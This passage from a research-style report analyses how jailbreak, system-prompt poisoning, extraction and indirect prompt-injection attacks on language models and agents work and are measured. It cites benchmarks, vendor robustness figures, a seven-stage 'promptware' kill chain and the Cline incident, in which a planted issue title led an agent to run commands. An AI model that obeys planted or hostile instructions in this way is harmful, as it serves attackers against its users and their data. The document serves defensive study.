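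The replay was also probably less effective than a live tester would have been. Human testers had written the messages in response to particular replies from other models, and nobody adjusted them when GPT-4o or Mistral answered differently. Some tactics also can't work when the conversation is folded into a single message. For example, the model can't be led to continue from its own refusal, because it hasn't refused yet.

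Still, these success rates are high for prompts sent without a prior conversation, which suggests that much of a multi-turn jailbreak's effect comes from the text of the user's messages. A folded conversation is a single-message attack under this reference's definition, because h is empty when the model receives it. A single-message benchmark could include such prompts to capture part of what it would otherwise miss.

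Folding may also make an attack easier to notice, because a filter that reads one message at a time then gets the whole request. Ha and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It labeled 66.1% of the original conversations safe, compared with 56.6% to 58.5% of the folded versions, depending on the layout.

### Invented dialogue and plain retrying

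An attacker can also write both sides of an imaginary conversation and send it as one message, so that the model seems to have already agreed to something. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues don't count this as a multi-turn attack. This fits the notation, because the invented dialogue is part of u and the model has not replied to anything.

Li, Han and colleagues point out that developer interfaces may let users edit the model's earlier replies, which their own testers could not do in a chat window. Those replies are part of h, so an attacker who edits them directly writes parts of h that an ordinary multi-turn attacker can only influence. Single-message studies leave out this attack too, although it is not escalation, because the attacker does not need to draw any real reply out of the model. A study that allows edited histories should say so, because this attacker has more control than someone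 typing into a chatbot.

Retrying a request in a fresh conversation is still a single-message attack, as the previous section noted. Asking again in the same conversation uses h, so it is technically a multi-turn attack, though without escalation. This is the persistence condition that gained two to six points.

Attackers can also use what they learn in one conversation to improve their prompt in a new one. PAIR automates this with a helper model that keeps refining the prompt. Sheta and Masoudi class it as multi-turn, while Li, Han and colleagues class it as single-turn. TAP, a branching version of PAIR, is also classified inconsistently. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues call it the canonical example of trajectory branching but leave it off their list of 45 multi-turn methods. This report counts both as single-message attacks because the target model sees only the latest prompt. The distinction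 affects what defenders can do, because no single conversation contains a history to inspect and the pattern appears only across attempts.

An attacker can also retry a whole conversation. Song and colleagues count a script as successful if it works within one, five or ten tries. Ten tries at a five-message script use 50 calls to the model, five times as many as ten tries at a single message. Counting calls instead of tries, as He and colleagues recommend for single-message attacks, makes the comparison fair.

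## Attacks on the system prompt

Multi-turn attacks leave the developer's instructions unchanged, but other attacks target them. People use the phrase "system prompt injection" for four such attacks. A malicious developer can write the system prompt. A third party can tamper with an honest developer's prompt, for example through a template that many developers copy. A user can send a message that imitates the system prompt or tries to override it. A user can also try to make the model reveal the prompt's text.

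| Attack | Who carries it out | Where the attacker's text goes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile developer | The person who writes the prompt | s | The model produces prohibited content |
| System prompt poisoning | A third party who alters the prompt | s | Other people get wrong or harmful replies |
| Direct prompt injection | A user | u | The model breaks a developer's instruction |
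| System prompt extraction | A user | u | The reply reveals the text of s |

Only hostile developers and poisoners change the system prompt s. Direct prompt injection leaves it as the developer wrote it, so a single-message study can include the attack without giving the attacker any new access. Whether the attack counts as a jailbreak depends on which instruction it overrides. A user who talks a shop's chatbot into recommending a competitor has broken the developer's rule but obtained nothing dangerous.

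Extraction also needs only a user's message, but it aims to make the model reveal its system prompt or other private text. Developers may keep business logic or even login credentials in a system prompt. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) classes extraction as a kind of direct injection, because it arrives through the same input field, but scores it separately. An override succeeds if the model measurably departs from its assigned persona or policy, and an extraction succeeds if the reply contains verbatim or near-verbatim fragments of the private text. A judge looking for harmful content would pass most extracted prompts as harmless, so a jailbreak study would miss successful extractions even if it tested for them.

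### Ranking instructions by source

A model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. Labels mark where each message begins, but nothing in the basic design makes the model treat one part as orders and another as information. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained classifiers to identify a text's role from a model's internal activity. When planted text merely sounded like a given role, the classifiers identified it as that role. Attacks that placed fake reasoning in user messages and tool outputs succeeded 60% of the time against leading models.

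Developers therefore try to train the distinction in. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024, ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. OpenAI later added a developer message between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the current ranking as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the i-th source's instructions allow, counting down from the highest rank. Then

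Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose a developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and a user asks for it. No reply satisfies both, so the model should drop the user's instruction and refuse. If the user instead asks for a reply in French, the model can follow both instructions. Taken literally, the formula would discard a user's whole message if any part of it conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, so it makes sense only if the model applies it to one instruction at a time.

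Ranking the system prompt above user messages protects against direct injection and extraction, where the attacker is a user. But it helps a hostile developer or someone who poisons the system prompt, because a model that follows its system prompt more reliably will also follow a malicious one more reliably. Defending against those attackers requires rules that no system prompt can override.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the highest authority to root rules, which come only from the Spec itself and which no message can change. Below them come system messages, developer messages, user messages and finally guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies have no authority by default. Only OpenAI can write system messages, so an outside developer's system prompt is a "developer message" in OpenAI's terms.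 In one of the Spec's examples, a system message states that the model is in a safety-testing mode and should ignore every safety policy. A user then asks for sexual content involving a minor, and the model should still refuse.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Developers still direct their applications within limits that OpenAI sets, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and developers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root rules. However, one rule, on controlling the side effects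 of the model's actions, moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models don't fully follow it. OpenAI says one reason is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI reports compliance with the whole Spec of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those scores cover matters such as tone and personality as well as the ranking of instructions, so they are a poor measure of resistance to attacks.

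### Training a model to keep the ranking

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini directly on the ranking with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. Each exercise pairs a simple high-ranking instruction, such as including a certain word, with an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. A helper model without safety guardrails fills the slot with an attack, testing drafts on GPT-5-Mini and revising them within a fixed budget. A short program then checks whether the final reply followed the high-ranking instruction.

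The team left jailbreaks out of the exercises because a program cannot grade them objectively. They included harmless requests that look forbidden, so that a model could not earn its reward by refusing everything. The table gives the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
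| System message against user message | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user message | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |

The last row is the most relevant to attacks by a hostile developer on a platform like OpenAI's, because it covers conflicts between the company's instructions and the developer's, and training did not improve the result. These conflicts are not necessarily attempts to obtain dangerous content, so the 14% failure rate is not a jailbreak rate. Still, training improved the model's resistance to users much more clearly than its resistance to developers.

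Training made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on a private set of questions fell from 71% to 66%.

Some of these tests use a language model as judge, which is a known weak point. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) gave judge models pairs of replies to conflicting system and user prompts. The judges often preferred the reply that followed the user and broke the system prompt, and most did significantly worse than random guessing. A detailed scoring guide may help, but a study of instruction conflicts needs to check its judge on such conflicts, because a judge that is reliable on harmful content may still rank these replies wrongly.

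### How well current models keep it

The most detailed recent measurements come from McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*. All three work at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. They ran 32 model configurations five times each on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. They passed similar tests without a conflict 96.6% of the time, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than from an inability to follow the instruction.

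| Model | Kept to the system prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning on | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% |

Closed models averaged 88.7% and open-weight models 78.6%. Scores also varied by type of instruction. Models kept within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but followed a blanket ban on using tools only 53.2% of the time. Restrictions on disclosing information, the category closest to extraction, averaged 82.0%. Grok 4.20 scored 68.5% in that category despite its high overall score, so a model's average is a poor guide to how well it follows restrictions on disclosure.

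These figures probably overstate how well the models resist attack. The simulated users either ask outright for something the system prompt forbids or make an ordinary-sounding request that would lead to it. They don't study a refusal and try again, as the human testers did when they limited GPT-5-Mini to 63.8%.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity predicted which instruction it would follow. Altering that activity raised its rate of following the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four conflicts. All the conflicts in the study concerned formatting,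 wording or style, and it is unknown whether the result carries over to safety rules.

### Poisoning

Jiawei Guo and Haipeng Cai of the University at Buffalo introduced the term system prompt poisoning. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, define it by comparing replies before and after the change. Let s be the original prompt, s′ the altered one, and X any non-empty set of user messages. Changing s to s′ is poisoning if, for every message u in X,

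M(θ, s′, h, u, d) ≠ M(θ, s, h, u, d)

The definition is too broad as it stands. It requires the reply to be different, not worse, so a developer who adds an instruction to answer in French would count as a poisoner. X may contain just one message. And because M is a random function, two replies can differ even when s′ and s are identical. A usable measure would compare how often a judge finds replies wrong or harmful under each prompt, over many messages:

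poisoning effect = failure rate with s′ − failure rate with s

An attacker can reach an honest developer's prompt by breaking into the application, exploiting a flaw in a software library it depends on, or intercepting traffic between the application and the model. Guo and Cai also include attackers who publish an app with a malicious prompt in it. These attackers are the developers, so they belong under hostile developers rather than tampering in the four-way split above, though the victims are the same.

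Their experiments covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The five tasks were classifying emotions in sentences, detecting spam, finding security flaws in code, comparing decimal numbers and answering logic questions. The researchers tampered with the prompt in three main ways:

- **Plain instructions that skew the answers**, such as an order to shift every score in one direction. These were highly effective on every model and task.
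- **Examples with wrong answers.** These mostly affected messages that resembled the examples. The effect spread further in a continuing conversation, because the model's earlier skewed answers became part of the context for later ones.
- **Examples with right answers but faulty reasoning.** These were typically effective on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and less so on the large reasoning models, which sometimes spotted the inconsistency. They had little effect on the smaller DeepSeek-R1, which often could not follow the faulty steps in the first place.

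Guo and Cai grade each of 26 combinations as highly, partly or not effective and give no success rates, so their results cannot be compared with the attack success rates in jailbreak studies. They also measured wrong answers rather than dangerous ones. They attribute the success of plain instructions to the instructions being clear and breaking no rules, which means that refusal training did not apply. That training would apply to a poisoned prompt that told the model to give out weapons instructions, but the experiments do not test how often such a prompt would succeed.

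The effect lasts because most programming interfaces keep no memory between calls, so the application has to send its stored system prompt again each time. An attacker who changes the stored copy once changes the input to every later conversation, with every user, until someone restores it. Starting a new conversation empties h but leaves s unchanged. If a poisoned prompt spoiled only 2% of replies in an application that handled 50,000 requests a day, a single intrusion would cause 1,000 bad replies daily.

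Affected users usually can't see the system prompt, and careful questioning helps them only a little. In a follow-up test on DeepSeek-V3, asking the model to reason step by step did not correct its faulty reasoning. On the decimal comparisons, the attack failed only when the user explained the correct method in detail, and a user who can do that has little need for the model's help.

The victim of system-prompt poisoning is the user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak. A single-message jailbreak study can therefore reasonably leave poisoning out, since sending harmful requests to a model would not reveal that its system prompt was corrupting replies to harmless ones.

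### What default settings hold fixed

Many studies send their test messages with the provider's default settings. This fixes s, but the experimenter may not know what it contains. According to the Model Spec, OpenAI may insert system messages whose contents, or even existence, developers are unaware of. Many models also start with a default prompt that encourages safe and helpful behaviour, as Guo and Cai note. It is useful to split s into two parts:

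s = (provider's part, developer's part)

A researcher who leaves the system prompt blank removes only the developer's part. The provider could change its own part between two runs of the same study, and the researcher would see only that the success rate had changed.

Real products almost always include a system prompt, so tests that leave it blank can overstate or understate how easily a product can be jailbroken. A recipe app that tells its model to discuss only cooking gives it an extra reason to refuse a question about explosives, and the high scores for staying on topic suggest that models mostly follow such limits. A prompt that sets the model up as an uncensored fiction writer could make it more likely to comply with some harmful requests.

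Small changes in a system prompt's wording can greatly affect how often models follow it. McCauley and colleagues tested models on the same 99 conflicts with three versions of the system prompt. On average, the models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. Telling them to ignore attempts to override the rule raised the average to 93.2%, and Qwen 3 235B's rate from 33.1% to 70.6%. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and the average fell to 85.0%. However, a reply had to contain that refusal to pass, so the models may have followed the original rule just as often.

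Earlier work found less benefit from prompting. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the 2025 benchmark IHEval showed that simply stating the hierarchy in the prompt does little when instructions conflict. The two findings are compatible, because a general statement that system instructions outrank user instructions differs from a specific rule with a warning attached. The models McCauley and colleagues tested are also mostly newer.

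A system prompt can lower the attack success rate just by making the model refuse more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) states this distinction in its title. Response bias is a model's general readiness to refuse, and discriminability is its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the standard model from signal-detection theory, discriminability is

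d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose a model with a blank prompt refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so that d′ is about 2.5. A new system prompt raises refusals of harmful requests to 90%. If d′ stays the same, refusals of harmless requests must rise to about 11%. The attack success rate has halved, from 20% to 10%, but the model is no better at recognising harm. A study that sends only harmful requests would report the change as a pure gain in safety.

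### When one customer writes everything

Studies that exclude system-prompt attacks usually do so because an ordinary user cannot edit the system prompt. That is true of someone typing into a company's customer-service chatbot, but not of a paying API customer. Under the Model Spec, developers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. One person with an account can therefore write the developer's part of s, all of h, and u, and send them in a single call.

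Ranking developers above users gives no protection here, because the attacker holds both roles and has no reason to make them conflict. The model also cannot detect whether there is a separate end user. The remaining defenses are the root rules, any system message that OpenAI has inserted, and whatever monitoring the company does outside the model. The 84.6% average for resisting users does not measure resistance to this attacker. The closest figure is the 86% for system messages against developer messages, which training left unchanged.

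Writing a system prompt does not always require programming. OpenAI lets people create custom versions of ChatGPT, and its Model Spec treats their creators as developers. Anyone who can build a custom version can try a hostile system prompt.

A customer who writes a hostile system prompt through a model's interface is making a system-prompt attack under the definitions used for single-message studies, even if they send only one user message. A researcher testing through the same interface could write a hostile system prompt just as easily, so one who leaves it blank is choosing to measure a weaker attacker than the interface allows.

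This choice matters more for open-weight models. The MLCommons benchmark tests eight of them against an attacker who has no access to the system prompt, as when someone uses another person's application. But someone who has downloaded the model writes its entire input, including the provider's part of s.

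## Tool-use exploits and instructions hidden in outside content

Single-message studies also leave d empty: the model reads no web pages, emails or other outside content. Most of these studies test a model that has no tools, so all it can do is write. Developers call a model that can use tools over several steps an agent. If aₜ is the agent's action at step t, such as a search or an email, then

aₜ = M(θ, s, hₜ₋₁, u, dₜ)

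dₜ₊₁ = whatever the software returns after carrying out aₜ

A judge in a jailbreak study reads the model's reply, but a judge of an agent has to check for changes outside the conversation, such as a deleted file or a money transfer.

Discussions of agent security often merge agent misuse, where the user asks the agent to do harm, with indirect prompt injection, where a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in something the agent will read.

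| | Ordinary jailbreak | Agent misuse | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | The user | A third party |
| What the attacker writes | u | u | Part of d |
| Who is harmed | Usually people outside the conversation | Usually people outside the conversation | Usually the user or the user's employer |
| What counts as success | The model writes prohibited text | The agent completes a harmful task | The agent does something for the attacker that the user did not ask for |

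Someone misusing a model with tools needs no more access than an ordinary jailbreaker and can work with a single message, but the model's output now leads to actions through those tools. Refusal training still applies, because the request itself is harmful.

That training helps much less against injection, where the action is often harmless in itself. One planted task in the benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024) is to send a security code to an outside email address. The agent should probably do this if the user asks, but doing it because of an instruction in an incoming email is theft. A judge can't tell these cases apart from the action alone and needs to know whose instruction the agent was following.

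According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), someone targeted the AI search company Perplexity in late October and early November 2026 with an agent running on an open-source penetration-testing tool. The agent was searching for cloud credentials on its operator's behalf, so nobody had to trick it. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It switched accounts whenever it reached a limit, and used more than 40. It got nothing from Perplexity in two weeks, though related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies.

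An attack that involves an AI tool is not always an injection. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, and the company lists compromised internal AI tooling among their methods. But in the company's account, as reported in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026), the attackers worked from an engineer's compromised computer, and there is no mention of planted text steering the tool.

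### Why planted text can steer an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through the morning's email and list anything urgent, and one of the emails contains a sentence worded as an instruction. An attack then takes five steps:

1. The model requests the inbox, and the software fetches it.
2. The software adds the text of every email to the model's input, marked as tool output.
3. The model works out its next action from the whole input at once. Its training favours the user's instructions over tool output, but the marking is only one of many influences on what it writes.
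4. If the attacker's sentence outweighs the marking, the model writes a tool call that serves the attacker.
5. The software carries out the call. It may check that the user has permission for the action, and the user does.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its authority gets it to act on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its output in a file there that happened to be the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. In the email example, the attacker cannot open the user's mailbox but the agent can.

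In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts in today's agents to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a close equivalent, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. By default, agents run whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority, wherever the idea came from. In experiments on three command-line coding agents, a file write refused by the agent's file tool went through when the agent used the command shell instead.

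Hardy's solution was to make each request carry its own permissions, so that a user's file name would come with only that user's rights. This does not work inside a language model, because each action depends on the whole input, and the user's influence on it cannot be separated from the email's. Defenders can apply the idea outside the model by restricting what the agent may do once it has read untrusted text.

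### Benchmarks for injection

*AgentDojo* puts an agent in simulated workplaces with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment, so the office environment, with 40 user tasks and six injection tasks, supplies 240 of the 629 cases. The benchmark checks both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's, because an agent that ignored all its email would be secure but unable to do its job.

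InjecAgent, also from 2024, tests 30 agents on 1,054 cases in which attackers plant text to harm the user directly or steal private data. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) cites the best-known results, in which attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time, or 47% when the attacker reinforced the planted instruction with an extra prompt. Developers have replaced these models several times since, so the figures are of historical interest.

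WASP, from 2025, tests agents that browse the web. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the benchmark uses simulated versions of GitLab, a site for sharing code, and the forum Reddit. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, while planted text pursues one of 21 attacker goals. WASP keeps two scores. One counts cases where the agent abandons the user's task and starts following the attacker, and the other counts only cases where it achieves the attacker's goal. The two are related as follows:

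P(goal achieved) = P(diverted) × P(goal achieved, given diverted)

The distinction affects how alarming the results look. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP as showing success rates between 16% and 86%, without specifying which score it means. These rates almost certainly measure diversion, since *ceLLMate* (2025) reports that WASP's attacks rarely succeed from end to end.

A low completion rate is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because the agent may have followed the attacker's instructions but failed to finish the task. Suppose planted text diverts a weak agent half the time, and the agent then completes the attacker's goal in 10% of those cases, so the attacker succeeds 5% of the time. If a better agent is diverted only a quarter of the time but completes the goal in 90% of those cases, the attacker succeeds 22.5% of the time. Completion rates therefore measure present harm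 better, but diversion rates are the better early warning because a diverted agent can do more harm as it becomes more capable.

WASP is also dated. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post the comment the user wants without reading the text that contains the injection. The paper's stronger version of WASP makes the choice of comment depend on that text, so the agent has to read it. It also replaces a conspicuous title about a "gentleman thief".

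Later tests replace fixed attacks with ones that adapt. *MUZZLE* (2026) searches for attacks automatically, and found some that begin in one web application and do damage in another. On a set of shared goals, WASP's fixed template succeeded 20% of the time on average, but the comparison favours MUZZLE because its developers chose goals on which it had already succeeded. *AutoDojo* (2026) brings adaptive attacks to AgentDojo, using a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. *ceLLMate* restricts what a browser agent can do. Its developers instead assumed that the attacker had already taken full control of the agent, and wrote scripts that carry out 12 of WASP's goals directly. This shows only whether the restrictions outside the model hold.

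### What developers reported in 2026

The fullest public comparison of recent models is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document published with the model, and uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The figures below show the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. They come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and, for Fable 5, from The Decoder.

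| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic published these results and its own models lead them, so independent replication would be useful, although the benchmark comes from another company. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% for fifteen. Fifteen independent attempts would give about 3%, so the lower figure suggests that, as with jailbreaks, some cases resist no matter how often an attacker tries.

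An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the final rate was still 57.1%. A model's attack success rate therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

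Measured robustness also depends on the attacker. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and compared it with human testers on indirect injections against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%, so relying on the human result would have made the model seem far safer than it was.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's tests of the later GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injections by the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect injections 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The test environments differed, so the ratio is only a rough comparison, but a tester who sent only user messages would have seen almost no successful attacks. In a safety overview published in September 2026, OpenAI describes its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to injection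 than Sol.

In some recent tests, every attack failed. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) recounts that an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 attempts to make it leak a secret. Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

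A simple calculation supports him. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 6,000 attempts that is 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success within about 1,400 more emails, which software can send cheaply. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover someone who invents a new technique.

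### Measuring misuse

AgentHarm, published in 2024, is the best-known public benchmark for misuse. It gives agents openly malicious, multi-step tasks and scores whether they refuse and how much of each task they complete. Both measures are necessary because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. An agent might agree to commit fraud but do little harm because it gets the steps wrong.

Developers now run their own versions of these tests. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 covers malicious use of coding agents, malicious use of agents that operate a computer, and automated influence operations, and it covers prompt injection separately. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, refuses malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones. The previous section described this trade-off between readiness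 to refuse and ability to recognise harm. It is especially difficult for coding agents because a security professional testing a client's system may ask for the same steps as an attacker.

In another system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as they did. This suggests that a model's replies to single messages don't always predict how often it will refuse misuse as an agent. The evidence is one developer's description of its own tests, and it doesn't include the size of either difference.

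### Promptware

Injection and jailbreaking can work together. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that attacks on agents have come to resemble malware and propose the name promptware for them. They divide an attack into seven stages, any of which an attacker may skip or combine:

- **Initial access.** Planted text gets into the model's input. This is the injection.
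- **Privilege escalation.** The text persuades the model to do things it would otherwise refuse. This is the jailbreak.
- **Reconnaissance.** The hijacked model looks for files, accounts and tools it can reach.
- **Persistence.** The text lodges somewhere the model will read again, such as a shared document or the assistant's long-term memory.
- **Command and control.** The model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
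- **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
- **Action on objective.** The agent steals data, spends money or runs the attacker's code.

In ordinary computing, privilege escalation means gaining access rights. In attacks on AI agents, it means getting the model to do things it would otherwise refuse, since the software already gives the model broad access. Injection alone is enough if the attacker only wants something the agent does routinely, but a jailbreak is also needed if the model would refuse.

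In the persistence stage, an attack can outlast the message that delivered it. An assistant with a memory may store the planted text and load it into every later conversation. The attacker then writes to d once and gains a lasting place in the model's input, much like someone who has poisoned the system prompt. Planted text can also spread quickly. In the 2024 demonstration known as Morris II, it made email assistants copy it into the messages they sent, which passed it to the recipients' assistants.

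Brodt and colleagues apply the scheme to 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. They report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in the abstract but at least 15 in the introduction, and their table lists 22. None of the three attacks from 2023 had more than three stages, and several from 2025 and 2026 had five. This increase may partly reflect which attacks researchers found interesting enough to demonstrate and publicise.

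Few of the cases in the table clearly include a jailbreak after the injection, if a jailbreak means getting content that safety training withholds, as it does in jailbreak studies. The table lists some form of privilege escalation for 33 of the 36 cases, but Brodt and colleagues define that stage broadly enough to include getting past an application's own instructions. Of those 33 entries, 22 read "instruction override" or "control bypass", and only two name a role-play jailbreak. Most of these attackers wanted an agent to read, send or run something, which models are trained to do, so better refusal training would address only a small part of the problem.

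The scheme also helps defenders see where to intervene. Brodt and colleagues cite Willison's "lethal trifecta" of conditions for data theft: the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, even if the model follows the planted instruction.

### Six agents in a chain

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which gives planted text more routes to reach an agent. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns tasks to agents that retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack 50 times each, and counted an attempt as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted role.

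| Route | Average success | Success with four defences |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool output, including documents | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 3.4% |

Poisoned documents were the most effective single method, succeeding in 24 of 50 attempts (48%). Planted text worked better through tools than through the user's input, as OpenAI also found for GPT-5.6 Sol. Messages between agents add another route for attacks, which a filter at the edge of the system does not cover.

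There are three reasons to discount the absolute figures. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old by 2026. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on all three and reported the highest rate, so 48% is the rate for the model most vulnerable to that attack. With 50 attempts, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, too wide to rank document poisoning above the other three tool-based attacks.

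Paul and Nandy report that the defences together cut the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. They say they weighted all 14 attacks equally, but the category figures in the table then average 3.2%, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. The reduction is large either way, though it applies to a fixed set of attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better.

In one defence, each agent signs its messages and the others reject anything unsigned. This stops an outsider from forging a message, but it should not stop a confused deputy that has already followed planted text, because its messages would still carry a valid signature. Limiting each agent's tools through the surrounding software is a stronger defence. In tests, even a fully hijacked document agent could not run code.

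### Planted text in the wild

Attackers have begun planting instructions on the public web. Google scanned archived web pages and found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Many of the injections Google found were pranks or harmless advice to AI systems. Others tried to steal credentials or delete files, and the security company Forcepoint found one that contained complete instructions for making a PayPal payment. Neither company saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency.

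These scans count traps but don't show whether any of them worked. A case at Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, is much better evidence of a successful attack. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5 to sort the bug reports ("issues") posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the assistant could run commands. In his *Post-mortem* (2026), Saoud Rizwan of Cline describes this as equivalent to giving every GitHub user the ability to run commands.

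The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. In his tests on a copy of the project, Claude had followed instructions planted in an issue's title every time (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He received no useful reply until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the assistant within 30 minutes of publication.

By then someone had probably already used the flaw. Early on 28 January, a user with a name like that of an official GitHub account posted an issue whose title contained an instruction copied from Khan's public tests, then closed it five minutes later. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity and identified it as the attacker's entry point.

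The assistant had no permission to publish software, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly job that did. An attacker who could run commands through the assistant could steal the job's publishing credentials by leaving tampered files there for it to load. Cline replaced its credentials in February but revoked the wrong token for one of its distribution channels. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, installing the program also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated AI agent. The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline found no malicious code in the release.

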